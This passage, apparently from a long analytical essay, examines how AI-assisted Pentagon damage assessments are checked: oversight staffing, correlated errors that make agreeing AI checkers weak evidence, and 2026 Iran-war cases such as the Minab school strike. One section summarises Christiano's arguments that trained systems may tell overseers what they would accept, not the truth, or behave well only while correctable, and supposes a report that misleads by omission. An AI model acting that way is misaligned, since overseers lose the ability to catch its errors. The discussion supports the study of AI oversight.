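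If all 1,400 reports had taken 200 hours each, staff would have spent 280,000 hours on them, roughly a year of full-time work for 140 people. At five hours each, the reports would have taken 7,000 hours. The actual time saved is uncertain because Michael was giving one example and reports vary widely in length.

The value of the time saved depends on how staff spent the other 195 hours. Much of it probably went to formatting, copying and waiting for approval, which Congress does not need. But an official who has to collect figures from several offices may notice that two of them disagree and call someone to find out why. An AI tool could also detect the conflict if asked, and might do so more reliably than a tired official. If nobody asked, it could hide the disagreement in a well-written paragraph. Staff could use some of the saved time to check the draft against the original records, but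 Michael's figures do not show whether they do.

Congress can ask GAO to examine any of these reports, and GAO now uses AI too. Its *AI Strategy*, published in August 2026, allows AI to help find patterns in data and speed up routine work but keeps people in charge of critical decisions. AI "cannot replace first-hand evidence and direct observation", which auditors gather through site visits and interviews.

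The strategy requires that a person review any AI output that contributes to an audit before it is used, that auditors be able to trace the output to verifiable source material, and that GAO disclose it. GAO also plans to require its teams to document where the data came from, how the software changed them, and which outside companies' systems processed them. It intends to monitor where AI may be altering GAO's own data.

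These rules address most of the ways an audit could inherit an error from the organisation it examines. An auditor who traces a claim back to the original record will not be misled by an AI summary, though he could still be misled by the record. If GAO documented which companies' tools it used, a reviewer could notice if GAO and the Pentagon had relied on the same one.

Much of this remains a plan. GAO rated its own progress in four of the strategy's five areas as "developing" and in the fifth, data and infrastructure, as "foundational", its lowest level. That fifth area includes tracing data sources, and GAO had not yet created the framework for doing so. The strategy does not address whether GAO will avoid the suppliers used by the agencies it audits. It may have little choice, because only a few companies make the most capable models.

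### The people who remain to check

The independence of the people who make such checks came under pressure in 2025. In January President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including the Pentagon's, Robert Storch. A 2022 law requires the president to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed, case-specific reasons before removing an inspector general, but Trump did not do so. Storch and seven others sued.

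In September 2025 Ana Reyes, a federal district judge in Washington, ruled in *Storch v. Hegseth* that the dismissals had broken the law. She did not order the government to reinstate the plaintiffs, partly because the president could remove them again after giving proper notice.

This weakens the office's independence in appearance, because later inspectors general know that a president can remove them without following the law and with little immediate consequence. It does not prove that the office has lost its independence of mind. Its staff published their critical audit of Advana more than a year after Storch's dismissal and did not soften their findings when the department rejected most of the recommendations.

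The Pentagon's independent weapons-testing office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, has lost much more of its capacity. It judges whether new weapons work before troops receive them. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered it to shrink from 126 authorised civilian positions to 30. Staffing had recovered only to 45 by September 2025, according to Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), which describes a GAO report of 30 June.

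The number of programmes under the office's oversight fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in 2025. Some had finished testing, merged or been cancelled, so the cuts do not explain the whole fall. The gap in oversight is clearest in the "middle tier of acquisition", a fast-track route that lets the services skip some of the usual steps in buying weapons. In February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 active fast-track efforts, although Congress had given it $10.6 million in 2024 to expand this coverage. Some of the office's staff warned that the services could use fast-track routes to avoid tests that the law requires.

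GAO concluded that weapons might reach troops with undocumented faults, but it did not identify a case where this had happened. It also asked whether the office needed its own repository of test data. The office currently relies on a system run by a contractor, the Institute for Defense Analyses.

There is little oversight of AI itself. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, a report to congressional committees dated 14 October 2026, examined the department's "Responsible AI" programme, which is supposed to make its AI systems safe and trustworthy. Officials reported 378 uses of AI across the department as of February 2026. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, whose data safeguards the inspector general had found lacking, leads the programme. The office once reported directly to the deputy secretary of defense, but since August 2025 it has reported to the under secretary for research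 and engineering, whose job includes developing new technology.

Oliverio (2026) reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* that the office had filled only three of its ten authorised Responsible AI posts by February 2026. The council that coordinates the programme did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025, which officials blamed on competing priorities, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a summary of the GAO report. Four parts of the department told GAO that they had problems during that time that the council could have helped with. The department accepted GAO's two recommendations, to define how the council should work and to deal with the staff shortage.

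The shortages vary across the department. It increased its funding for audit support between 2025 and 2026 and invested $200 million in AI agents and other automation. More than 1,600 auditors worked on the 2025 financial audit. By these figures, the department has added capacity to check its accounts while cutting the office that tests its weapons and leaving most of its AI oversight posts empty. Those posts were vacant during a wider cut of about 78,000 civilian jobs in 2025. GAO found that the department had no plan to review the effects of that cut, according to Air Force Times' *Pentagon failed to assess impact of cuts to civilian workforce, watchdog finds*.

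GAO also surveyed ten parts of the department about one AI project each. The projects included weapons for recognising targets and seeing through camouflage (Eisner, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, NPR, 2026). The ten chosen projects cannot represent all 378. According to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026), four respondents said that none of their project's requirements matched the department's principles for responsible AI. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor what the AI produced.

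## Why agreement between AI systems is weak evidence

With so few people available to check AI output, the Pentagon could have a second AI system check the first. The value of that check would depend on how accurate the second system is and whether it fails on the same cases as the first. Statisticians call errors correlated when two assessors tend to make them on the same cases.

### How many errors survive a check

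A wrong assessment survives if the assessor makes the error and the checker then misses it. The share of all assessments that are wrong and stay wrong is therefore:

surviving errors = error rate × chance that the checker misses an error

The second factor concerns only the cases that the assessor got wrong, so a checker's accuracy across all cases does not reveal it.

In an invented example, an AI system produces 10,000 assessments and gets 1,000 of them wrong. Two other systems check the assessments, and each misjudges 20 per cent of them. The first checker's mistakes are independent of the assessor's, so it misses 20 per cent of the assessor's errors. The second shares the assessor's blind spots, perhaps because both learned from the same images, and it misses 60 per cent of those errors.

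| | Independent checker | Similar checker |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong assessments caught | 800 | 400 |
| Wrong assessments missed | 200 | 600 |
| Correct assessments disputed | 1,800 | 1,400 |
| Cases where checker and assessor agree | 7,400 | 8,200 |
| Share of those agreed cases that are wrong | 2.7% | 7.3% |

Staff would probably prefer the similar checker because it agrees with the assessor more often and raises fewer false alarms, which saves them work. But they would find half as many errors, which an official could mistake for an improvement in the assessments, while three times as many errors stayed hidden. No one could tell which kind of checker they had from the verdicts alone. They would need to know the truth in at least some of the cases.

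The usual measure of overlap is a correlation, *r*, which is 0 when two assessors' mistakes are unrelated and 1 when they always fail together. In the example, *r* is 0 for the independent checker and one third for the similar one, so a fairly modest correlation triples the hidden errors.

### What several opinions are worth

Adding more checkers helps less than their number suggests. Suppose *n* systems each estimate how many vehicles a strike destroyed. Their errors all have the same variance, σ², which measures how widely the errors scatter, and every pair of systems has the same error correlation, *r*. The variance of their average is then:

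σ²/*n* × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

If the systems were independent, the average of *k* estimates would have a variance of σ²/*k*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent opinions that the *n* estimates are worth:

*k* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Ten estimates with a correlation of 0.5 between them are equivalent to only 1.8 independent estimates. A thousand would be equivalent to just under two, because the equivalent number can never exceed 1 divided by the correlation.

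The formula is exact for averages of numbers but only approximate for votes. It also leaves out any bias the systems share. If every system overcounts destroyed vehicles by 10 per cent, their average will also be 10 per cent too high.

### Models that make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared language models' answers on two public leaderboards. On the first, with 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, two models that both got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. On the second, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent.

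Voting doesn't remove mistakes of this kind. On the legal questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 per cent, while the best single model scored 90.5 per cent. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but nobody could have identified that answer without already knowing the law.

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some of this overlap arises because some wrong options are more tempting than others and some questions are hard for everyone. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that any claim that models agree "too much" depends on how independent models are assumed to behave and on which models and questions are included. That is a fair objection to the comparison with random guessing. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tried to answer it by simulating independent models that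 had the same error patterns on questions of similar difficulty. On the main set of questions, difficulty explained 7 to 14 per cent of the gap between the real panel and the simulated one.

The reason two systems fail together affects the remedy, but not the number of hidden errors. A differently trained model may help if both systems learned the same faulty pattern, but only other evidence will help if the image doesn't contain the answer.

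More capable models may not be more independent of one another. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models were more likely to make the same errors, even after controlling for developer and, where known, underlying design. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in its own group. Agreement beyond what accuracy alone would predict rose with capability.

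Better models can leave fewer errors undetected even if the errors they still make are harder to find. For example, if the error rate fell from 10 to 5 per cent while the checker's chance of missing an error rose from 40 to 60 per cent, undetected errors would fall from 4 to 3 per cent of all assessments.

Goel and colleagues also tested AI "judges", models that mark other models' answers. Nine judges marked the answers of 39 models to 8,707 questions without seeing the answer key. Every judge gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own, and the link remained after the researchers allowed for the models' actual accuracy. A large model from the Chinese company Alibaba marked a smaller Alibaba model correct 71 per cent of the time and a Meta model 67 per cent, although the Meta model scored 51 per cent on the multiple-choice version and the smaller Alibaba model 41 per cent.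 The study established only a correlation. Judges would produce this pattern if, as Kim and colleagues describe, they accepted wrong answers that they would have given themselves. An AI system that marked another's damage assessments could overstate their accuracy in the same way.

### How much the panels in experiments were worth

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, had three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google estimate probabilities for 568 questions that the forecasting site Metaculus had already resolved. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, so by the formula the three were worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. (Spiro gives 1.3, which is the limit for any number of models with that correlation.) All three also overestimated the chance of a yes answer, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, and averaging their forecasts would not have removed that bias.

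The figure of 0.77 probably overstates how alike the models' judgement was. Spiro calculated each error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, which was 1 for yes and 0 for no. Three forecasters who answered 50 per cent to every question would therefore have perfectly correlated errors, though they might have been honest about events nobody could predict. This kind of uncertainty matters less in a damage assessment, which concerns something that has already happened, but an uninformative photograph could have a similar effect. The models may also have seen some outcomes in their training data, but leaving out 154 questions where this seemed likely hardly changed the correlation.

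Kohli's test avoids the problem of unpredictable events. Nine models from seven families classified how one sentence relates to another, such as following from it or contradicting it, and Kohli took the majority verdict of 100 people as the right answer. On 1,000 items, the nine models were equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. They were unanimous on 319 items and wrong on 9.1 per cent of those, whereas independent models of the same accuracy would have been wrong on about 0.02 per cent. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike. Panels of ten people were equivalent to four to six independent votes, but Kohli drew their answers at random from the pool of 100 for each item, so the estimate could not capture habits that particular people share.

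Those models are old by the standards of late 2026. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested more recent ones, including GPT-5.6 Sol from OpenAI, Claude Opus 5 from Anthropic and Grok 4.5 from xAI. The models chose the better of two answers in 400 cases where the preferred answer was known. Each was right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent models would have. At the study's 8 per cent error rate and error correlation of 0.56, one model would miss about 60 per cent of another's errors, as the similar checker did in the invented example.

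| Panel | Number of models | Average error correlation | Worth in independent opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting models from three companies (Spiro) | 3 | 0.77 | 1.2 |
| Models from seven families (Kohli) | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| GPT, Claude and Grok (Hossain and colleagues) | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Three Gemini models from Google (Hossain and colleagues) | 3 | 0.42 | 1.6 |
| Six leading models and five weaker open ones (Hossain and colleagues) | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |

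### From exam questions to sensor data

Nearly all of this evidence comes from language models that learned from much the same public text and were answering written questions, usually multiple-choice. The detectors in the Maven Smart System learned from labelled images, many of which are presumably classified, and the system also draws on radar, heat and other sensors. Nobody has published an error correlation for military assessment systems, so there is no basis for applying a figure such as 0.56 to them. Their correlation could be lower because the sensors differ, or higher because several models have learned from the same scarce labels.

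The closest public evidence concerns damage to buildings. Guo, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbourhood shortcuts in building damage assessment from very-high-resolution satellite imagery*, tested nine models that grade damage by comparing satellite images from before and after a disaster. The models had very different designs but were trained on the same images, and their overall scores were similar and fairly high. Damage usually occurs in clusters, so a model can score well by judging a building from its surroundings. When a damaged building stood among mostly intact ones, the nine models missed it between a third and half of the time.

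To find out why, Guo and colleagues copied buildings into other neighbourhoods without changing their pixels and showed the results to seven of the models. In disasters other than floods, the models called an intact building damaged 73 to 87 per cent of the time when it was placed among heavily damaged ones. They recognised a damaged building among intact ones only 11 to 23 per cent of the time. When the researchers removed the building but left its ruined surroundings, the models still reported damage at more than half of the empty spots.

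A precise air strike often damages one building on an otherwise intact street, and a miss in a heavily bombed district leaves an intact building among ruins. If military models had learned the same shortcut, several could agree that the missed target had been destroyed. The published rates do not show that the nine models failed on the same buildings, but their shared habit makes that likely.

The study also tested two remedies. Combining three ordinary models of the same type raised their overall score but barely improved their accuracy on buildings that differed from their neighbours, which went from 66.9 to 67.4 per cent. Combining one ordinary model with one given only the building and one trained on buildings with swapped surroundings raised accuracy on these buildings to 70.1 per cent. This modest gain came from changing the models' inputs and training data.

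Sometimes models make the same errors because of the sensor's limits. *Ten Architectures, One Error* (Faghih, Ashrafi and colleagues, 2026) tested how well ten very different models identified ground cover in an image of farmland that recorded 204 narrow bands of light for every pixel. In one run, all ten misclassified the same 1,779 of 39,191 test pixels. Even if each model had independently got a third of the pixels wrong, fewer than one pixel would be expected to be wrong in all ten. Most of the shared errors confused two types of ground cover that were nearly identical in the sensor's data. No vote among the ten could have corrected those pixels, because none of the models had the right answer. Someone standing in the field might well have told the two types apart, as the farmer's son in Kosovo could tell Haun what the barn had contained.

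This was a single scene, and how much models share their errors depends on the task. *HiBug2* (2025) grouped images by their features and found the tenth of the groups on which each model did worst. These worst groups overlapped by 86 per cent across four object detectors, but by only 31 per cent across three image classifiers. Maven's models do a lot of object detection, so the higher figure is the more worrying one.

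General-purpose models that read both images and text fall somewhere in between. *Test-Time Hinting for Black-Box Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that when at least one of a pair of leading models got a question wrong, both did about a third of the time. When both were wrong, the reason was the same in up to 76 per cent of cases. An AI model assigned the reasons, so its biases may have affected the 76 per cent figure.

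### Whether more vendors would help

On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon expanded the list of companies whose AI models it allows on its most highly classified networks from one to eight, according to Kane and Chaudhry. The department could now use one company's model to check another's. Having several suppliers also protects against faults peculiar to one company, such as a bad update or an outage.

Eight AI models offer less protection against shared mistakes than their number suggests. Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies, and 0.40 between three Google models. At a correlation of 0.42, eight models would provide about as much evidence as two independent ones. Kohli found that the three pairs of models with the most similar errors each combined models from different companies. Counting providers may therefore overstate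 how diverse a system is, a point also made in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026).

Hossain and colleagues did find a way to get more independence. The errors of leading models and much weaker open models had a correlation of only 0.07, and adding five of the weaker models to six leading ones raised the panel from the equivalent of 1.9 independent opinions to 3.8. But the weaker models were right only about two thirds of the time when choosing between two answers. The mixed panel's majority vote was less accurate than that of GPT, Claude and Grok on one set of questions and more accurate on another. Even a coin toss is independent of every model, so a useful checker also has to be accurate.

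In a small experiment by Zietsman (2026), four AI reviewers looked for one planted bug in each of five short programs, without a description of what the programs should do. One program swapped the fuel reserves that aviation rules require for jets and for piston aircraft. Google's reviewer found the error in all five attempts, while the other three never did, and Claude defended the swapped values as the correct rule. A model from another company was therefore useful here, but a majority vote would have rejected its answer by three to one. All four reviewers missed a violation of a medical coding rule in every attempt. Tests written from the actual rules caught all five bugs, but the tests' author knew where the bugs were. Five bugs are too few to show how often only one reviewer would find an error or all four would miss it, and two of the four reviewers used Anthropic models.

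Zietsman concludes that diversity reduces correlation but does not supply ground truth. The same is true of Maven. If models from eight companies read the same satellite image, they would all rely on one piece of evidence, and all eight could be wrong if the image showed a good decoy. Their disagreements would still be useful if staff treated them as a reason to look for more evidence instead of settling them by vote.

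Kane and Chaudhry add that the Pentagon has not expanded its staff or facilities for evaluating AI to match the longer list of vendors. Without such evaluation, the department would not know how often the eight companies' models fail together on its own data.

### Errors that training could reward

In these experiments, models fail together because they learned from similar material or face the same ambiguous data. Training could also more directly produce errors that the checker misses, because developers reward a model for output that its graders accept. The strong claim that people will never find some errors comes largely from arguments about this possibility.

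Paul Christiano, a researcher who helped develop methods for training AI on human feedback, made an early version of the argument in his essay *What failure looks like* (2019). He argued that machine learning is much better at pursuing goals that people can measure than goals they cannot. For example, a system trained to reduce reported crime could succeed by discouraging reports instead of preventing crime. As such systems became more capable, people would find it harder to notice that the measures no longer matched what they cared about. Christiano also described a more sudden failure, in which systems that seek influence behave well while people can still correct them, and many then fail together during a crisis.

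The coalition's count of civilian deaths in Iraq had the same kind of weakness as reported crime figures, because a death normally entered the count only if someone noticed or reported a problem. That gap arose without AI, but Christiano worries that a capable system could exploit such gaps systematically.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), which Christiano wrote with Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, set out the problem more precisely. In its example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault, and people judge its work through a camera. A thief could take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the lens. The system's internal predictions might include the theft even though the video looks normal, so its developers train it to answer questions about what has happened.

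The system could report what its own predictions imply, or what a person watching the video would conclude. Training would reward both equally, because the developers can only grade answers when they can establish the truth, and in those cases the two methods give the same answer. They differ only when the video misleads people, which is when an honest answer matters most.

The same problem could arise with a damage-assessment model. If developers train it on analysts' verdicts, it gets a perfect score by predicting what an analyst would conclude from the image. Where a decoy fools the analyst, the model would learn to label the decoy a tank, even if some detail in the heat data indicated otherwise. This would not require any intention to deceive. An analyst fooled by the same decoys would then miss all of these errors when checking the model's output.

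Christiano, Cotra and Xu wanted a training method that would work even in the worst case, so their scenario is not a forecast. It also falls short of the strong claim as long as someone can open the vault. They considered more elaborate thefts that would also defeat extra sensors, but today's assessment software cannot stop a survey team from inspecting a wreck in person. It can influence which wrecks the team visits if the team chooses its sites from the software's list.

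An AI-written assessment could also mislead by omission, which is hard to detect from the finished text. Suppose a model drafts a damage assessment without mentioning that the post-strike image never arrived. A second model that reads only the draft would have no reason to object, even if it was trained very differently. A checker with access to the list of files the first model requested could quickly find the gap.

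## What could be checked in the 2026 war with Iran

American forces struck about 1,000 targets on 28 February, the first day of the 2026 war with Iran, and more than 13,000 in 38 days, with Maven and Claude supporting the campaign. Evidence against official statements still reached the public within days. If people could no longer discover errors in AI-assisted assessments, the change should have appeared first in this war. The war is only a partial test of that strong claim, however, because the Pentagon has published neither its damage assessments nor a record of which ones AI helped to write. Outsiders therefore cannot show that an AI system produced a particular wrong assessment. The war is better evidence of which ways of discovering errors remain available when software does much of the work.

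### Official claims and intelligence estimates

On 9 March President Trump told CBS News that Iran's missiles were "down to a scatter" and that the country had nothing left in a military sense. On 1 April he told the nation that very few of its rocket launchers remained. A week later Hegseth said that the campaign had made Iran's military "combat-ineffective for years to come".

Classified estimates from the same period were much less favourable. In early April, CNN's *US intelligence assesses Iran maintains significant missile launching capability, sources say* (Britzky, Bertrand and colleagues) cited three people familiar with recent intelligence who said that about half of Iran's launchers were intact, along with thousands of attack drones and a large share of its coastal cruise missiles.

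In May The New York Times described newer assessments in an article that The Philadelphia Inquirer reprinted as *U.S. intelligence shows Iran retains substantial missile capabilities*. According to those assessments, Iran still had about 70 per cent of both its mobile launchers and its prewar missiles, and had regained access to 30 of its 33 missile sites along the Strait of Hormuz, which carries roughly a fifth of the oil the world uses.

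The Pentagon's spokesman called CNN's report "completely wrong". After the Times article, a White House spokeswoman said that anyone who thought Iran had rebuilt its military was either delusional or speaking for Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Neither gave a figure for surviving launchers. The figures that did reach the public measured different things:

| When | Whose figure | What it counted | Result |
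|---|---|---|---|
| 19 March | Hegseth | Ballistic missile attacks on US forces, compared with the start of the war | Down 90% |
| Early April | US intelligence | Launchers still intact, possibly including buried ones | About half |
| Early April | Israeli military | Launchers ready to use, excluding buried ones | 20–25% |
| Early May | US intelligence | Mobile launchers that Iran still fielded | About 70% |
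| Early May | US intelligence | Underground missile facilities at least partly operational | About 90% |

### Destroyed, buried or repaired

The buried launchers probably explain much of the gap between the American and Israeli figures in April. If they explain all of it, then of every 100 launchers Iran had before the war, about 50 were destroyed, 25 to 30 were trapped in caves and tunnels, and 20 to 25 were ready to use. Both figures would be correct, since only the higher one includes the trapped launchers. An officer planning the next week's air defences would need the lower figure, and a diplomat thinking about the next year would need the higher one.

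Hegseth's 90 per cent figure measured the fall in attacks. Attacks become less frequent when bombs destroy launchers, but also when rubble blocks a tunnel, crews hide, or a government saves its missiles for later. Whatever the reason, the fall was good news for the troops under fire, but it was a poor indicator of how many launchers were left.

The May figure is harder to explain. If half the launchers were destroyed in April, Iran could have recovered at most the other half by clearing every tunnel. To reach 70 of every 100, it would have had to repair or build 20 more, unless analysts had wrongly counted some launchers as destroyed. Only such a miscount would be an error of assessment. The two estimates may also not be comparable, because the May one covered mobile launchers and the April total may have left out some buried ones.

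The reopened missile sites don't prove that the earlier assessments were wrong either. The Pentagon had few bunker-busting bombs to spare, so at many sites planners tried to seal the entrances instead of destroying everything inside. An analyst who reported in March that a strike had closed a tunnel could have been right about both the physical damage and the base's inability to fire that week. Iran then used the ceasefire to dig out the sites. The BBC's *More than 50 Iranian military bases damaged in US strikes*, published in June, identified repairs at at least four missile bases in satellite images. At Tabriz, the images appeared to show cleared roads, excavated tunnels and construction machinery.

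Some official statements are wrong by any of these measures. If a fifth of Iran's launchers were ready to fire, it had something left in a military sense, and if it fielded most of them in May, it was not combat-ineffective for years. In late May Trump said that Iran's navy was "totally gone". Iran has two navies, however, and a source told CNN in April that the Revolutionary Guard's navy had kept about half of its capabilities. Central Command said it had damaged or destroyed more than 155 vessels, but an analyst at the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington research centre, said it was unclear which navy they came from. The command's figure also combined damage with destruction, as NATO's count did in Kosovo.

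Very little is public about how the intelligence agencies reached their estimates. The Times mentioned several streams of collection, including satellite images and other surveillance technology. Neither news organisation described how analysts processed the material, whether AI tools sorted or summarised it, or how much of it Central Command had already used for its own damage assessments. It is therefore unclear whether the agencies' evidence or processing differed from the command's. Like the Kosovo survey team's count of wrecks, the finding is more credible because it was unwelcome to the Pentagon. It became public only because people with access to it spoke to reporters. Trump had said that suggesting Iran's military was doing well was "virtual treason".

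### The satellite images

Outsiders can check some claims about a war without anyone's permission if they can buy satellite images of it. Planet Labs, a San Francisco company, photographs most of the Earth's land once a day. In the first days of March, CNN used the company's images to show the ruined operations centre in Kuwait where an Iranian drone had killed six American service members. The Pentagon had not yet given details of the attack, according to *Blind Spots* (2026), an article in the Columbia Journalism Review.

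On 6 March Planet announced a four-day hold on new images of the Gulf states, Iraq and nearby conflict zones. Within a week it had extended the delay to 14 days and added all of Iran. On 4 April it stopped routine releases indefinitely and applied the hold to images taken since about 9 March. Planet told customers that the US government had asked all satellite companies to withhold images voluntarily, and that Planet would release some case by case. TheWrap's *Satellite Company Halts Distribution of Images That Help Press Cover Iran War* (2026) reported that the hold was to last until the conflict ended, and that the Pentagon would not comment on whether it had made such a request. The hold covered images from roughly the last 29 days of the 38-day campaign.

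Planet had earlier explained, in a note quoted in CBS News' *Satellite companies curb access to Mideast imagery* (2026), that it did not want adversaries to use its images to target allied troops and civilians. Todd Harrison, a former US Air Force captain, defended this reasoning in an article by the BBC's Matt Murphy, *Concerns after satellite provider restricts Iran images following US pressure*. Iran has limited satellites of its own, and good commercial images would help it choose targets and carry out its own battle damage assessment.

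CJR found no evidence that Iran had used any American company's images, and Iran already had a Chinese-built satellite. Sam Lair, who researches weapons proliferation, thought a two-week delay solved the targeting problem and suspected that embarrassing coverage was the reason for the longer hold. He is right about ships and aircraft, which move, but a two-week-old photograph of a radar site can still show Iran whether its drone hit the radar. A longer delay therefore has some military value, which would have to be weighed against what everyone else lost by not having the images.

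No legal limit applied to the hold because it was voluntary. American satellite companies need a government licence that allows officials to order them to withhold images, a power known as shutter control that the government has never formally used. Under rules revised in 2020, any such order must cover the smallest area and last the shortest time necessary, but a company that agrees to a request has no order to challenge. Planet also had a commercial reason to agree. Nearly 60 per cent of its revenue in a recent quarter came from defence and intelligence customers, according to Michigan Public's *How governments have tried to hide information about the Iran war online*, an NPR report. Vantor, its largest American competitor, also restricted access but said it was following its own policies.

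Reporters found other sources. BBC Verify, the broadcaster's fact-checking team, used older Planet images and foreign suppliers to confirm damage at 51 Iranian bases, about a quarter of the 197 that the intelligence company Janes believes exist. European public satellites still covered the region, but a New York Times journalist said he could not make out vehicles in their images.

The Washington Post checked American statements against satellite images that Iran had published of its strikes on bases used by US forces. The reporters compared these with older Planet images and blurrier European ones, and concluded that the Iranian images were genuine. They identified 217 structures and 11 pieces of equipment that Iran had damaged or destroyed at 15 sites, far more than officials had acknowledged. Ten of the structures did not appear in Iran's images, and the reporters found them in older Planet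 images.

Planet lifted much of the hold at the start of July, after nearly four months, according to SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026). The company released about 250,000 images, which showed damage at nearly 800 military sites, according to Israel National News' *Satellite photos show scope of damage to Iran* (2026). A Janes analyst told the BBC that the damage was consistent with American and Israeli accounts of a broad campaign. However, satellite images could confirm only what had happened on the surface.

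Access to satellite imagery is still incomplete. Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026), published on 29 November, summarises a New York Times opinion article by the analyst Ollie Ballinger and the journalist Zach Toombs. They wrote that the restrictions had reached Gaza and southern Lebanon and that Planet had only partly restored access to the region. The House Intelligence Committee has asked the Pentagon and the director of national intelligence for a new plan to regulate satellite companies that work for the government. A former head of the US Office of Space Commerce said that Chinese and other competitors had quickly offered images of the same places, so the restrictions may have hindered journalists more than Iran.

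The July release shows that withholding an image does less damage than never taking it. Planet's satellites kept photographing, so its archive records what a site looked like in March even if someone has since cleared the rubble. For some strikes, the hold left almost no chance of exposing an error for months, which was too long for outside checks to influence decisions during the campaign. Benjamin Strick, an investigator who works with such images, told CJR that outside checks matter most in the first 24 to 72 hours after a strike, when people still dispute what happened.

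Other sources of evidence were also becoming harder to get. Iran had cut off most internet access inside the country, and police in Qatar and Abu Dhabi arrested hundreds of people for filming or spreading what they called false information. The founder of an Australian mapping company reported a surge in fake satellite images, which are easier to expose when a genuine image of the same place is available.

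### The school in Minab

The war's best-known error occurred on its first day, when three missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. Just Security reported that at least 165 schoolchildren, teachers and parents died, while Iranian state media later reported that 168 children and 14 teachers died.

Trump first suggested that Iran might have been responsible for the strike. Hegseth said it was under investigation and that "Open source is not the place to determine what did or did not happen." But open-source investigators, who work from public images and video, had already determined a good deal. Satellite photographs showed a precise hit on the school and on the Revolutionary Guard naval base next to it. Iranian state media published video of the attack. GIJN's *Satellite Companies Restrict Journalists' Access to Images from the Iran War* (2026)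 describes how Bellingcat, an investigative group, compared the missile in that video with film taken over Tehran of a Tomahawk, an American cruise missile that Iran does not have.

Looking for the cause, NPR found in older satellite images that the school had once been part of the base and had been walled off sometime between 2013 and 2016. Its report, carried by Michigan Public (2026), suggested that an outdated American target list might still have shown the school as a military building.

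On 11 March The New York Times reported the military's preliminary findings, which agreed. According to Human Rights Watch (2026), the military found that a targeting mistake caused the strike, because Central Command officers had set the coordinates using outdated data. The Defense Intelligence Agency had labelled the building a military target when it belonged to the base. Asked about the report that day, Trump said he did not know about it, according to Kyiv Post's *Targeting Mistake Led to US Missile Strike on Iranian School*. Human Rights Watch argued that the findings showed a violation of the laws of war, because the military had not taken every feasible precaution.

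Outsiders could establish whose missile it was and roughly why it hit a school, but they needed insiders to tell them how the old label had survived. In July three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's software for developing targets had warned that some intelligence was old and needed rechecking, and that officials had bypassed the alerts to save time. A separate surveillance tool had detected the change at the site, but its finding never reached the target database, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). In September *Pentagon probe finds 'cascade of preventable failures' behind US strike* (2026), from Iran's state-run Press TV, cited officials in the inquiry as saying that the military had known within hours that it was responsible. Press TV has an interest in the story, but its account is close to CNN's,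 in which a source said that officials knew within days how the mistake had happened.

The Pentagon was much slower to publish. It opened an investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. In July lawmakers demanded the findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October Bloomberg reported that the document had been nearly finished for months and that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to hold it until after the 3 November midterm elections at the earliest, according to a summary by Crust News, *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026).

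The role of AI in the strike is mostly unknown. The published accounts do not name the software that displayed the alerts or identify it as Maven, and they do not establish whether an AI model proposed the school as a target or whether the tool that noticed the change used AI. An officer could have made the error described without AI, by copying coordinates from an old database. AI could have contributed indirectly by helping planners prepare more targets for the first day than analysts could recheck. This is an inference, though CNN's sources did say that analysts had been unable to update all the information in time.

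On this account, the software was right and people ignored it. The case also shows why agreement between systems is weak evidence, since any number of models reading the same database would have agreed that the building belonged to the base. A photograph of the wall was enough to show they were wrong, and it had existed for about ten years.

Conditions for discovering the Minab strike were unusually good. Many people had died in a named place with a public purpose, Iran was eager to publish the evidence, and Planet photographed the site before its hold on imagery began. Strick thought that without that early imagery the strike might have remained a contested claim. If the same missiles had struck on 15 March, most reporters would probably not have received the best commercial pictures of the damage until July.

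### The nuclear sites a year later

The disagreement over the June 2025 strikes began earlier and has lasted longer. The Defense Intelligence Agency's first report estimated that the strikes had set Iran's nuclear program back only months. According to Price, Jalonick and colleagues (2025), in *Defense Department intelligence report suggests U.S. strikes only set back Iran's nuclear...*, it also found that Iran's centrifuges were largely intact and that Iran had moved at least some of its highly enriched uranium before the strikes. The White House called the report "flat-out wrong".

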